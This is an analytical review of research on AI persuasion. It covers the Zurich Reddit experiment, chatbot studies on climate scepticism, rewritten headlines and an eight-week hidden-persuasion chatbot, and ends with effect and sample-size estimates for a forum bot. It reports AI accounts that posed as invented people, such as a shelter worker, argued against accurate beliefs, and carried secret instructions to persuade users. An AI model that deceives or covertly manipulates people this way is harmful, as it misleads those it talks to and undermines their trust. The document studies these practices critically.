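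The community-style comments did about 8 points worse than the generic ones, with an interval from roughly 0 to 15 points. Imitating successful comments seems to have been a poor way to write persuasive ones. Cima and colleagues' raters also marked down models trained on Reddit conversations.

### Were the AI comments better than people's?

Human commenters chose which posts to answer rather than being randomly assigned them, and they decided when to reply and how much effort to make. The 3% baseline averages over all their direct replies to posts, including careless ones and ones that arrived when the discussion was nearly over.

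Timing could matter a lot. Tan and colleagues found that in discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. An account that comments 15 minutes after a post appears will usually be among the first. The Zurich researchers report that their results held up when they allowed for timing, but give no figures.

The AI comments also differed in length, with half running to 226 words or more. Longer replies won more often in the data from Tan and colleagues, and *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView* found that the forum's most successful persuaders wrote longer comments than equally active users. Kevin Munger makes the same objection more generally in *do not worry about ethical implications*, arguing that few people are willing to write forum comments as long as those a language model will produce.

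One scoring rule seems to have favoured human commenters over the AI accounts. If a person's comment started a conversation, the researchers counted a delta awarded anywhere in it as a success for that comment. The AI accounts seem to have had few such conversations, since the archive of their comments contains 1,532 comments across 1,515 discussions.

The researchers also compared the AI comments with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The generic comments did better than about 99% of these users and 96% of the experts, defined as users who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year. Munger calls the ranking among users meaningless because the study did not control for effort. That seems too harsh for the experts, who presumably do make an effort. But the experts also chose which posts to answer, and the success rate behind the ranking depends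 on the dropped posts.

Even with a perfect human baseline, the 17% would not be the share of posters who changed their minds because of the AI. In the earlier data, when no language model was involved, between 30% and 47% of posts led to a delta. An AI comment that makes the obvious objection first may earn a delta that would otherwise have gone to a person making the same point an hour later. To estimate the AI's effect, researchers would have to leave a random selection of eligible posts without AI comments and check whether those posters were less likely to award a delta to anyone.

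### Counting the deleted posts

The researchers excluded 583 posts because of something that happened after their accounts had commented on them. This is the same kind of mistake as judging tone only among people who replied. Munger argues that excluding them could explain the entire effect.

Deleted posts probably differ from the rest. A poster who loses interest or dislikes the answers may delete the post instead of awarding a delta. Moderators also require posters to engage with challengers promptly, so they may remove posts by people who would never have awarded a delta.

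We can find the lowest possible success rate by assuming that none of the comments on deleted posts changed anyone's mind:

lowest rate = published rate × 478 ÷ 1,061.

For the generic comments, this gives 16.8% × 0.45 = 7.6%. The calculation assumes that people deleted about the same share of posts in each group, but the researchers do not report those shares.

| | Published rate | Every dropped post counted as a failure |
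|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 7.6% |
| Personalised | 18.0% | 8.1% |
| Community style | 9.0% | 4.1% |
| Comments by people | 2.7% | 1.2% to 2.7% |

The human rate of 2.7% needs the same adjustment, but it is unclear whether that figure excludes deleted posts. If it does, and the same share of human comments was on deleted posts, the human rate falls to 1.2% and the generic comments still do about six times as well. If it already includes deleted posts, it stays at 2.7% and the generic comments' advantage falls to just under three times.

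So the deletions alone could explain a large part of the gap, though probably not all of it. Combined with timing, they could explain all of it. If early human comments do three times as well as the average one, their rate would be about 8%, slightly above the lowest rate for generic AI comments. Both assumptions are deliberately unfavourable to the AI, and the true comparison probably favours it more. The AI probably beat the average human comment, but the experiment can't show that it beat a long, early comment by someone who was making an effort.

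A rate of 7.6% would also lower the community-style comments' ranking against individual users. At 9%, they did better than 75% of the experts.

The news site The Decoder reported 137 deltas for 1,783 AI comments, or 7.7%, which allows a rough check on these figures. Its totals cover more comments than the abstract does and may include follow-ups, so the close match with the lowest rate is partly luck. But 17% does not seem to have been typical of everything the accounts posted.

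Some posters may not have been people. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, point out that with so much AI-written text on Reddit, the researchers may have been testing whether language models can persuade each other. *I understand your perspective* (2026) uses r/ChangeMyView posts from before 2016, partly because no language model could have written them. An experiment on a live forum can't avoid the problem this way.

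### Invented experience

The AI comments used invented personal experience as evidence, as well as making arguments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces one in which an account claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have "seen firsthand" how talk of men against women hurts the most vulnerable.

This was common. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that moderators released after the experiment. They used a language model to label the identities claimed and the kinds of authority invoked in each comment.

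| What the comment contained | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| A claim by the writer to a personal identity, job or experience | 43% |
| An appeal to personal experience | 65% |
| A reference to an outside source, such as a law or study | 75% |
| A claim to formal credentials | 4% |
| Agreement or a concession | 73% |
| Disagreement or correction | 93% |

The 65% may be too high. One comment labelled as an appeal to experience begins by explaining why schools give detention, with no sign of a personal story, although one could come later in the text. The researchers themselves checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors, so the 43% of comments that came from a writer with a made-up background is probably the safer figure.

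At least 66% of the comments must have combined agreement with disagreement, since the two shares add up to 166%. This fits the finding that concessions are associated with deltas. A typical comment therefore had a courteous opening, an objection, a source and often a story. Any of these could have helped it earn a delta, which users award for the comment as a whole.

Researchers can't yet separate the effects of the AI comments' different features. The archive doesn't show which of the three groups a comment belonged to, and Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether comments with invented experience won more deltas. They found that people on the forum appeal to authority much less often than the AI comments did, but they took the human figures from other studies, not from the same discussions. The archive also covers more discussions than the 1,061 in the abstract. According to the moderators'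 statement in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the experimenters switched partway through from arguments based on values to personalised and fine-tuned ones, which may explain the difference.

The difference between argument and testimony matters for climate. In the ski-resort example, an account could claim to have run the lifts there for thirty winters and watched the season get shorter. If the man then accepted that the climate was warming, he would have trusted a witness who did not exist, and the experiment would not show whether temperature records could persuade him.

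The accounts did not always argue for the truth either. Direct replies on r/ChangeMyView have to challenge the post, whatever it says. When a poster called a group of people stupid, one AI comment defended them by saying that they included over 3,000 architects and engineers, probably a reference to a petition that disputes the official account of the 11 September attacks. If someone had posted that humans cause global warming, an AI account replying directly would have had to dispute some part of that. The delta rates therefore include any success in talking people out of accurate beliefs.

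### Climate posts and climate sceptics

None of the examples in the abstract, the moderators' statement or the analysis by Jaidka and Ahmed is about climate. The researchers sorted posts by topic and report consistent results across topics, but they do not list the topics or the results for each.

Climate comes up on r/ChangeMyView, so the accounts may well have answered a few posts about it. If 2% of the 478 posts were about climate, that would be about ten posts and one or two deltas, too few to draw conclusions about sceptics. Some of the ten would probably be by supporters of climate action who wanted to debate nuclear power or carbon taxes. The screening step would also have removed posts about the weather of 2024, and recent weather sets off many arguments about warming. The archive is public, so anyone could search it for climate comments and read the replies.

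Even if the experiment had included many climate posts, they would have come from unusually open-minded sceptics, in a forum where conceding a point is normal. Petruzzellis and colleagues found that r/ChangeMyView users were more likely than similar users of r/AskReddit, a general question forum, to later change which political forums they took part in. The researchers attribute this partly to open-mindedness.

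In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, none of the 35 answers from sceptics contained a concession. If sceptics had conceded at the 17% rate at which r/ChangeMyView posters awarded deltas to generic comments, the chance of seeing no concessions would be 0.83^35, or about 0.15%. At the 3% rate for human comments, it would be about 34%. The Zurich rate clearly did not carry over to the climate bots, although the bots' older model and misdirected replies may explain this as much as the audience does.

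The subject may matter as much as the forum. Petruzzellis and colleagues cite a study by Priniski and Horne, who found that factual evidence helped change minds on r/ChangeMyView in general, but not on social and moral topics, where people offered such evidence more often. Climate science is a factual subject, but Americans' views on it follow party lines so closely that debates about it may resemble moral ones.

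## What AI arguments do to climate sceptics who agree to take part

Survey experiments can measure changes in belief, which researchers could only guess at in the forum studies. In most of these experiments, AI-written arguments made climate sceptics slightly less sceptical. More than half of the best-documented effect disappeared within a month, and a smaller effect found by another team was gone after two weeks. All the participants had agreed to take part, so an unsolicited reply will probably achieve less.

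### A benchmark: one newspaper article

Ordinary journalism also changes sceptics' beliefs a little, so an AI argument is only interesting if it does better or reaches people more cheaply. Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, recruited 1,000 American climate sceptics through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and analysed answers from 935 of them. Two-thirds read one of 60 real news articles about climate change, each no longer than 500 words. The control group read about space exploration or investment in education.

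Immediately afterwards, people who had read about climate change scored 0.23 SD higher on beliefs about how serious and urgent it is (p < 0.001). On a 100-point scale with an SD of 25, that would be a rise of about six points. Their support for climate policies and their intentions to act did not change significantly. Participants could also give part of a real bonus to an organisation campaigning for or against climate policy, but the articles did not significantly affect what they gave.

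The researchers also averaged the four outcomes into a general index, which rose by only 0.072 SD (p = 0.013). If the index effect is a plain average of the four separate effects, the three outcomes other than belief together contributed

4 × 0.072 − 0.230 = 0.058 SD,

or about 0.02 SD each. An AI study that asked only about beliefs should therefore be compared with the 0.23, and one that also counted policy support and behaviour with the 0.07. By the standards of climate communication, 0.23 is a good result. Tohidi and colleagues cite an analysis of 76 earlier experiments in which the average effect was 0.08 SD.

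Before the experiment, the researchers asked other people to predict how persuasive each article would be. Sceptics thought the articles would make fellow sceptics more opposed to climate action, by 0.52 SD, while advocates of climate action expected almost no effect. Both groups were too pessimistic. The 35 articles that both groups expected to backfire had about the same effect as the 21 that only the sceptics expected to backfire. Predictions for individual articles were no more accurate, but each article had only about ten readers, too few for anyone to have predicted its result well. These findings give some reason to doubt members of a sceptic forum who insist that no argument will ever move people like them.

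### Conversations about a person's own doubt

Unlike an article, a language model can respond to each person's particular doubt. For *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* (2025), Czarnek and colleagues asked people to describe their main reservation about climate change, and 1,947 did. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group talked to ChatGPT, which had instructions to address their reservation. The control group talked to it about an unrelated topic. The third group also had an unrelated conversation, then read a standard message about the scientific consensus.

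The conversations about climate made people significantly less sure of their reservations, while the consensus message had no significant effect on how sure they were. Both improved general attitudes to climate action, but the conversations improved them more, especially people's willingness to accept sacrifices.

This is the most encouraging result in the field, but many of the participants were not sceptics. The most common reservation, that climate change has natural causes, came from 15% of them, or about 290 people. Another 10% felt overwhelmed by the problem and 8% worried about what climate policies would do to the economy. Someone who feels overwhelmed by climate change plainly believes in it. If the researchers divided the 290 evenly, about 97 people talked to ChatGPT about natural causes. Comparing 97 people with 97 others would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD:

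detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/97 + 1/97) = 0.40 SD.

So the overall success doesn't establish how well the conversations worked on people who reject the human cause of warming.

The comparison with the consensus message was also somewhat one-sided, because telling people that scientists agree does not address a concern such as the loss of coal jobs. The conversations may have worked better because they were relevant, lasted longer or let people argue back. A person could also have written a relevant answer, and Schäfer and colleagues note that researchers rarely compare AI messages with human-written equivalents.

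Two experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that the back-and-forth itself helps. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports one experiment on theories about the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and one on theories about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. A conversation with a language model reduced belief in the participant's own theory by 7.0 points out of 100 in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk one, compared with an irrelevant conversation (0.38 and 0.37 SD). Compared with a static list of information, the reductions were 5.6 and 6.5 points, which implies that the list alone reduced belief by only about one point.

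Those theories were new, though, and people may not have been very attached to them, while a climate sceptic may have defended the same position for twenty years. A single newspaper article moved sceptics by 0.23 SD, so static text seems to work better on climate than it did on these conspiracy theories. That would give a conversation less of an advantage over static text.

### Smaller effects in an Australian study

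Hornsey and colleagues at the University of Queensland tested ChatGPT on climate sceptics for *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate scepticism* (2025). The conversations reduced scepticism, but the effects were modest and varied between their studies. According to Scimex's summary for journalists, *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*, the researchers thought the model worked best when the information was personalised and the conversation natural.

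Part of the gap between the two teams' results may come from their control groups. According to Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, the Australian control group read a press release about a climate science report. This is a tougher comparison than a chat about an irrelevant topic, because the press release could itself reduce scepticism. If talking to ChatGPT reduced scepticism by 0.3 SD and reading a press release reduced it by 0.2, the Australian design would show an effect of only 0.1, while the design used by Czarnek and colleagues would show the full 0.3, even though the conversations were equally persuasive.

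Comparing a climate conversation with an irrelevant chat shows whether talking to a model about climate works better than doing nothing, while comparing it with a press release shows whether a chatbot is worth building when people could be sent a link instead. But the choice of control can't explain why the Australian results differed from one another.

Another experiment found no effect on climate beliefs. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes conversations with ChatGPT-4o, lasting five rounds or five minutes, about false or unsupported beliefs. People became less certain of all the beliefs that appeal to Democrats and most of those that appeal to Republicans. The exceptions were beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. Whether participants were told they were talking to a human expert, a layperson or ChatGPT did not seem to affect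 how persuasive the conversation was.

Five minutes may be too short to change a belief that a person has defended often. Attribution scepticism, the doubt that humans are causing climate change, may also be harder to shift than other doubts about climate. It was the most common reservation in the study by Czarnek and colleagues, so the most useful next experiment would be a separate, larger test on people who hold it.

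### How fast the effects fade

In the study by Czarnek and colleagues, about 35% to 40% of the conversations' effect remained after one month. If a conversation had lowered someone's conviction from 80 to 70, it would have risen back to about 76 by then. Remshard and colleagues put the remaining share at roughly 36%, and report that the Australian effect had disappeared after two weeks.

These two results look contradictory, but may not be. If an effect shrinks at a constant rate and 36% of it remains after 30 days, the share remaining after *t* days is

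share remaining = 0.36^(*t*/30).

At this rate, about 62% of the effect remains after 14 days. If the Australian effect started at 0.15 SD and faded at the same rate, it would be 0.09 SD after two weeks, and a study would need about 1,900 people in each group to detect it reliably. An effect that seems to have disappeared may only have become too small for the study to detect.

The same formula leaves only about 5% after three months. That estimate may be too low, because people often forget most of a conversation quickly and then remember the rest. One follow-up can't distinguish a steady decline from a rapid one that has levelled off. Researchers would have to question the same people at least twice more, say after one month and after six, and include those who had dropped out, since they may well differ from those who keep answering. Schäfer and colleagues found that follow-ups in this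 field typically last between a few weeks and a few months.

Conspiracy beliefs seem to return more slowly. In a study by Costello and colleagues that the same review describes, conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth, and the effect lasted at least two months. This may be because few people hear the conspiracy theory they believe repeated every day, while climate sceptics keep hearing sceptical arguments from politicians, friends and the news. If so, the effect on climate sceptics should fade fastest among regular members of sceptic forums, who choose to read such arguments. No survey experiment seems to have tested this.

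Even a lasting belief may not affect what people do. Participants in the study by Czarnek and colleagues only said they would accept sacrifices, while the readers of newspaper articles, who had real money to give away, gave no more than the control group. Schäfer and colleagues also describe experiments by Doudkin and colleagues in which AI persuaded simulated people easily but barely changed the behaviour of real ones. Testing climate arguments on a language model playing a sceptic could therefore give far too optimistic results.

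### Whether sceptics move further than supporters

Sceptics often change more than supporters in these studies, but two statistical effects can produce this pattern even if sceptics are no easier to persuade.

A *ceiling effect* occurs when people already score so high that they can hardly go higher. Suppose that an argument closes a tenth of the gap between a person's belief and 100:

change = 0.1 × (100 − starting belief).

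A sceptic whose score starts at 20 gains 8 points, while a supporter whose score starts at 90 gains 1. The argument is equally good for both, but the sceptic's score has more room to rise.

People who already support climate policies can have little room to raise their scores. In a trial, Remshard and colleagues recruited 1,201 Americans who were already concerned about climate change. Some discussed climate actions with a language model, others searched the web, and a control group did neither. Average support for climate policies was between 84.6 and 85.8 out of 100 in every group. The conversations were about personal choices, such as transport and heating, so these high scores are not the only possible reason policy support stayed the same. Supporters' answers did change somewhat on questions where scores had more room to rise. People who talked to a model with built-in climate knowledge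 ranked the effects of different actions more accurately than the control group, by 0.23 SD. They also reported stronger intentions to take high-impact actions, by 0.18 SD, though that difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

People selected for an extreme answer tend to give a less extreme one when asked again, an effect called *regression to the mean*. For example, 200 people might each have a settled belief of 30 out of 100, but on any given day half answer 20 and half answer 40. Researchers label the 100 who answered 20 "strong sceptics" and question them again a week later. Half of this group now answer 20 and half 40, so their average has risen from 20 to 30, although they have read nothing in between.

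A control group separates the chatbot's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. If 50 of the strong sceptics talk to a chatbot and their average score rises from 20 to 33, while the other 50 talk to nobody and theirs rises from 20 to 30, the chatbot's effect is 3 points. Without the second group, it would look like 13.

Regression to the mean may have inflated an early result that writers on AI persuasion still cite. In late 2021 and early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Chen and colleagues had more than 3,000 people chat with OpenAI's GPT-3 about climate change or the Black Lives Matter movement. According to the Wisconsin Energy Institute's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change*, the hundreds of people who were least supportive of climate science at the start moved 6% towards the supportive end of the scale. They changed more than other participants, but supporters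 had less room to move. The researchers also selected this group by its low initial answers and compared those answers with later ones, so some of the 6% would probably have appeared without any chat. The study was an interesting first attempt, but the size of its effect is no guide to what current models can do.

Comparisons with a control group avoid regression to the mean, and they do not agree on who changes most.

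| Experiment | Who changed most |
|---|---|
| News articles (Tohidi and colleagues) | Weak sceptics, by 0.28 SD on beliefs; strong sceptics changed less |
| Conversations about reservations (Czarnek and colleagues) | No difference by prior climate beliefs; Republicans changed less than Democrats and Independents |
| Conversations about the attempt on Trump (*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*) | No difference by starting belief |
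| Conversations about the killing of Kirk (same paper) | People who believed their theory more strongly |

The first row needs a correction. Tohidi and colleagues report an effect of 1.15 SD on the beliefs of strong sceptics, but also describe it as significantly lower than the 0.28 for weak sceptics. The 1.15 is presumably a misprint for 0.15, which would fit the overall effect of 0.23 if about 60% of the sample were weak sceptics. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it is believable that strong sceptics would move about half as far as weak ones.

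In the Kirk experiment, a person who started 40 points higher on belief in a conspiracy theory dropped about 6 points more. We would expect this if starting belief limits the drop, since someone who barely believes a theory has little belief to lose. The Trump experiment shows no such pattern, but chance could explain the difference between the two results.

Prior beliefs made no difference in the study by Czarnek and colleagues, probably because everyone rated a reservation they had chosen themselves. A supporter might rate their feeling of being overwhelmed at 80, and a sceptic might rate their belief in natural causes just as high, so both ratings could fall a long way. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that the two have changed their minds about different things.

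Sceptics may also resist an argument more than supporters do but have more room to move, and these two effects can cancel out. A sceptic who starts at 20 out of 100 and closes 5% of the gap to 100 moves 4 points, as does a supporter who starts at 80 and closes 20% of the gap. A study could therefore find "no difference by prior belief" even if sceptics were much more resistant. Researchers who want to compare the two groups should report where each started as well as how far it moved.

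### Disliking the conversation

In the GPT-3 study, the participants least supportive of climate science were less satisfied with their chats, rating them at least half a point lower on a five-point scale than other participants did. Yet they reported a larger change in attitude. Some of that change may be a statistical artefact, but the result still suggests that satisfaction is not a reliable sign of persuasion.

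But irritation may reduce the effect. In the experiment with newspaper articles, strong sceptics reported slightly more negative emotion after reading about climate change (0.17 SD, p = 0.071), whereas weak sceptics' feelings did not change. Tohidi and colleagues suggest that negative emotion may stop committed sceptics from updating their beliefs. It is also possible that people get annoyed because they reject what they read. More hopefully, Schäfer and colleagues cite a study by Plechatá and colleagues in which AI-driven climate communication was more engaging than text, especially for people with little curiosity about the subject. Such people are often bored rather than opposed, so they may differ from the regulars of r/climateskeptics.

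*Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, September 2026) reports an online experiment in which American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change. Participants rated its answers as more credible if they were younger, already knew ChatGPT, paid more attention to climate change or accepted the scientific consensus more fully. They also gave higher ratings to positive and richly worded answers.

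None of these correlations shows that ChatGPT persuaded anyone. ChatGPT generally presents the consensus view, so supporters of that view may call it credible just because they already agree. If supporters rated its credibility at 4 out of 5 and sceptics rated it at 2, credibility and acceptance of the science would be strongly correlated even if nobody had changed their mind.

The findings on wording are also hard to interpret, because Wang measured the tone of ChatGPT's answers in real conversations, where they depended partly on what people typed. Someone who asks a friendly question tends to get a friendly answer, and may have been inclined to trust it anyway. Wang also found that answers with more signs of authority, such as references to experts or institutions, were associated with slightly less extreme climate attitudes after adjusting for differences between participants. But people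 with moderate attitudes may have asked the kind of question that leads ChatGPT to cite an institution. To find out whether authority persuades sceptics, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see the same answer with or without the reference, and then ask what they believe about the climate.

### Headlines rewritten for sceptics

In all the conversation experiments, researchers presented the argument to participants. Outside a study, sceptics often avoid climate news, and a message whose effect fades within weeks would have to reach them repeatedly. In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025) therefore tested whether a language model could get sceptics to choose climate news for themselves.

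Meta's Llama 3 rewrote the headlines of real articles to be accurate without contradicting someone who thinks climate change is not happening. For example, "Aircraft turbulence is worsening with climate change. Studying birds could help" became "Birds may hold the key to predicting turbulent skies". The articles themselves stayed the same.

About 2,000 Americans, including roughly 470 sceptics, then used a simulated social media feed of 20 headlines. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either the original climate headlines or the rewritten ones. Participants voted each headline up or down and bookmarked ten to read later. The rewritten headlines raised sceptics' upvotes by 11 percentage points (p = 0.014). Sceptics' bookmarks rose by 7 points, but that could be due to chance (p = 0.157). Supporters showed no significant change in either. The pattern was strongest among the most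 sceptical participants and held however the researchers measured scepticism.

It is less clear what the sceptics were upvoting. The new headline about birds doesn't mention climate change, so a sceptic who likes it may just be interested in birds. Another headline, which originally defended climate science against a misleading satellite video, became "Experts say satellite images alone cannot detect sea level rise". A professional fact-checker approved all the headlines in the experiment, but a sceptic who read only this one could easily take it as support for their side.

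Participants next read one of the climate articles they had bookmarked. Only nine of the 20 headlines were about other subjects, so anyone who bookmarked ten had to include at least one about climate. The researchers then reminded participants of their earlier answers about climate change and let them revise those answers. On average, beliefs moved towards the scientific consensus by 0.8 to 2.7 points out of 100, depending on the question.

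The shift was about the same whether people had seen the original headlines or the rewritten ones. Both groups read a climate article, so there was no control group to show what would have happened without one. Seeing their old answers probably kept people from changing them at random, which limits regression to the mean, but it may also have hinted that the researchers hoped for a change, a possibility Bago and colleagues acknowledge. The average also covers all participants, about seven in ten of whom were supporters. The experiment therefore shows that rewording can make climate news more appealing to sceptics, but not that it changes their beliefs.

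Some sceptics also seem to have felt misled. On two of the four measures of prior belief, the more sceptical participants were significantly more likely to regret bookmarking an article if the headline had been rewritten. A later analysis suggested that the milder headlines had led them to choose gloomier articles than they otherwise would have.

Like a headline, the opening line of a forum reply affects whether a sceptic reads on. A bot could open with the part of the subject that already interests the sceptic, as long as the rest of the reply goes on to discuss it. Someone would still have to check the wording. Of the 58 headlines that Llama 3 rewrote, 11 failed to make the article more appealing to a separate group of sceptics, and the fact-checker rejected another 19 as inaccurate or not relevant enough.

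## From an agreed conversation to an unrequested reply: expected effects and sample sizes

An unrequested counterargument probably shifts a sceptic's belief by a few hundredths of a standard deviation (SD) after a month. This is a rough estimate, since nobody has measured the effect in a forum. It rests mainly on a November 2026 experiment in which a chatbot slipped political arguments into everyday conversations. To detect an effect this small, researchers would need thousands of sceptics, probably more than r/climateskeptics could supply.

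### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Most people who use a chatbot want help with a trip or a spreadsheet, not a political debate. To find out how far an AI could persuade such people, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

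- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally.
- For 1,106 people, the control group, the chatbot had no such instruction.
- The other 632 used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation during the final survey in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

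Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved people 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, while the single open conversation moved them 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. The smaller effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069.

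The hidden arguments often had no chance to work because the subject never came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the people in that group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested money-related questions on the home page, which raised the share to 60%. Yet they had chosen basic income partly because it comes up easily. Everyday money and work topics appeared in 4.5% of conversations, compared with 0.04% for abortion.

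Even though the arguments were hidden, people who got them were somewhat more likely than the control group to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD), and they were less willing to recommend it (0.11 SD).

### Why the gap was tenfold

Velez and colleagues stress how rarely a persuasive conversation comes about in ordinary use, but rarity explains only part of the gap. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected nobody else, then

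effect on those reached = effect on everyone assigned ÷ increase in share reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 = 0.067 SD.

The published figure is 0.068 before rounding. So if the chatbot had reached everyone, the effect would have doubled, but it would still have been a fifth the size of the open conversation's effect.

Timing explains some of the rest. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended, whereas many of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the time of the survey. Among people who had a suitable opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect on those reached was 0.14 SD (standard error 0.05). This suggests that a fresh hidden argument has about twice the effect of the average one, though the estimate is imprecise and people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't. The open conversation's effect presumably faded too,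 but the researchers cancelled the follow-up that would have measured this. In a pilot on the same platform, a chatbot that praised social media's effect on mental health shifted opinions by 0.17 SD at first, but the shift shrank to 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD after nine.

The remaining gap, a factor of about two and a half, probably reflects the arguments themselves. A typical conversation with hidden arguments had about 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Having more of these conversations didn't make up for the shorter arguments. The third of people whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded.

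### Where a forum reply fits in

A reply in a sceptic forum shares features with both treatments.

| | Hidden argument | Open conversation | Forum reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the subject | The chatbot | The researchers | The sceptic |
| Typical length | 54 words | 212 words | Often under 80 words |
| Audience | None | None | Anyone who reads the forum |
| Source | A familiar assistant | A chatbot inside a survey | An unfamiliar account |
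| Had the person agreed to talk? | Yes, about other things | Yes | No |

The main advantage of a forum reply is its relevance. The man who posts a photo of a snowy ski resort has raised the subject of climate himself, so the bot doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up. But he has also taken a position in front of people who share it, on an issue that divides the American parties. Views on basic income are much less settled, which is another reason the researchers chose that topic.

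The reply's brevity is a serious handicap. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well language models and human experts changed people's minds about British policy issues. The models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale and professional canvassers by 5.9 points. They also wrote far more, at 294 words per message compared with the debaters' 54.

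The researchers then coached the debaters and made the AI write messages of about 55 words, with pauses of about 92 seconds. The AI lost its advantage, and the AI and the debaters each moved people by roughly 10 points. Because the researchers restricted length and speed together, we can't tell which mattered more. Length probably matters more in a forum, where people expect to wait for an answer.

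Ten points is still a large effect for short messages, but the restricted AI sent about six per conversation, to people who answered each one. The Reddit bots of 2023 sent only one. A climate bot that wrote short follow-ups would come closer to the conditions in which short messages are known to work, if the sceptic kept answering.

These effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

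### Is AI persuasion scarce outside experiments?

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, contrasts the impressive experiments with the lack of visible results elsewhere. In the 2026 American midterm elections, one campaign used a chatbot to text voters, and only 1.7% of those voters replied. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models described five operations, none of which gained much of an audience. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention and tend to trust the AI. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks real-world influence may be harder to achieve. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that the models' advantage over professionals extends beyond the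 laboratory.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Between 10% and 20% of the voters who answered the campaign's chatbot stayed engaged for an hour or more, compared with a typical conversation of 14 minutes in the debater experiments. The campaign struggled to reach people, and its figures don't show whether the chatbot persuaded those it reached. Tadepalli also argues that Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated advertising and then did about four points worse than the polls predicted in key races. But polls miss for many reasons, and an error of that size would hide a half-point gain from advertising, so the results don't rule out many small effects.

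The argument applies only partly to forums. On Reddit, two-thirds of the bots' replies got an answer, compared with 1.7% of the campaign's messages. A bot in a sceptic forum can therefore get attention, whether or not it changes beliefs.

### Estimating the effect on a forum

As Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, the overall impact of a message depends on how many people see it as well as on how persuasive it is. For the sceptics a bot replies to, a simple version is

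effect on the forum = share who read the reply × effect per reader × share of the effect that lasts.

None of the three numbers is known for climate sceptics on Reddit, but other studies suggest plausible ranges.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who read the reply | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Initial effect per reader | 0.07 SD | 0.14 SD | 0.23 SD |
| Share left after a month | 20% | 36% | 60% |
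| Effect after a month | 0.007 SD | 0.035 SD | 0.124 SD |

In 2023, people answered 47% of the replies the bot addressed to them, and others presumably read theirs without answering, so half is a cautious minimum for the share of replies read. The effects of 0.07 and 0.14 SD come from the hidden arguments about basic income, and the 0.23 SD is the effect of a newspaper article on sceptics. The 36% is the share of the effect that remained a month after conversations about climate reservations. The 60% is the share that remained after three weeks in the social media pilot, and the 20% is a guess.

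The middle case almost matches the 0.034 SD for hidden arguments, but only by coincidence. The low case may underestimate the effect, because the 0.07 SD already includes some fading. But none of the cases allows for replies that strengthen sceptics' views. The high case is nearly 18 times the low one, so the calculation is more useful for planning an experiment than for predicting its result.

Silent readers could matter more than the poster a reply addresses. If a reply moves the poster by 0.1 SD and each of 50 silent readers by 0.02 SD, the readers' combined movement is ten times the poster's. Nobody seems to have counted how many sceptics read such exchanges or measured the effect on them.

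It is also unclear whether the effects of repeated replies to the same sceptic would add up. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that a short partisan article or video clip can influence opinions for up to a week. They concluded that an experiment would need an unrealistic number of people to detect effects accumulating over several exposures.

### How many people a test needs

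With two groups of equal size, the number of people needed to detect an effect of *d* SD reliably (four times out of five) is

*n* per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² = 15.7 ÷ *d*².

Because the effect is squared, halving it quadruples the number of people.

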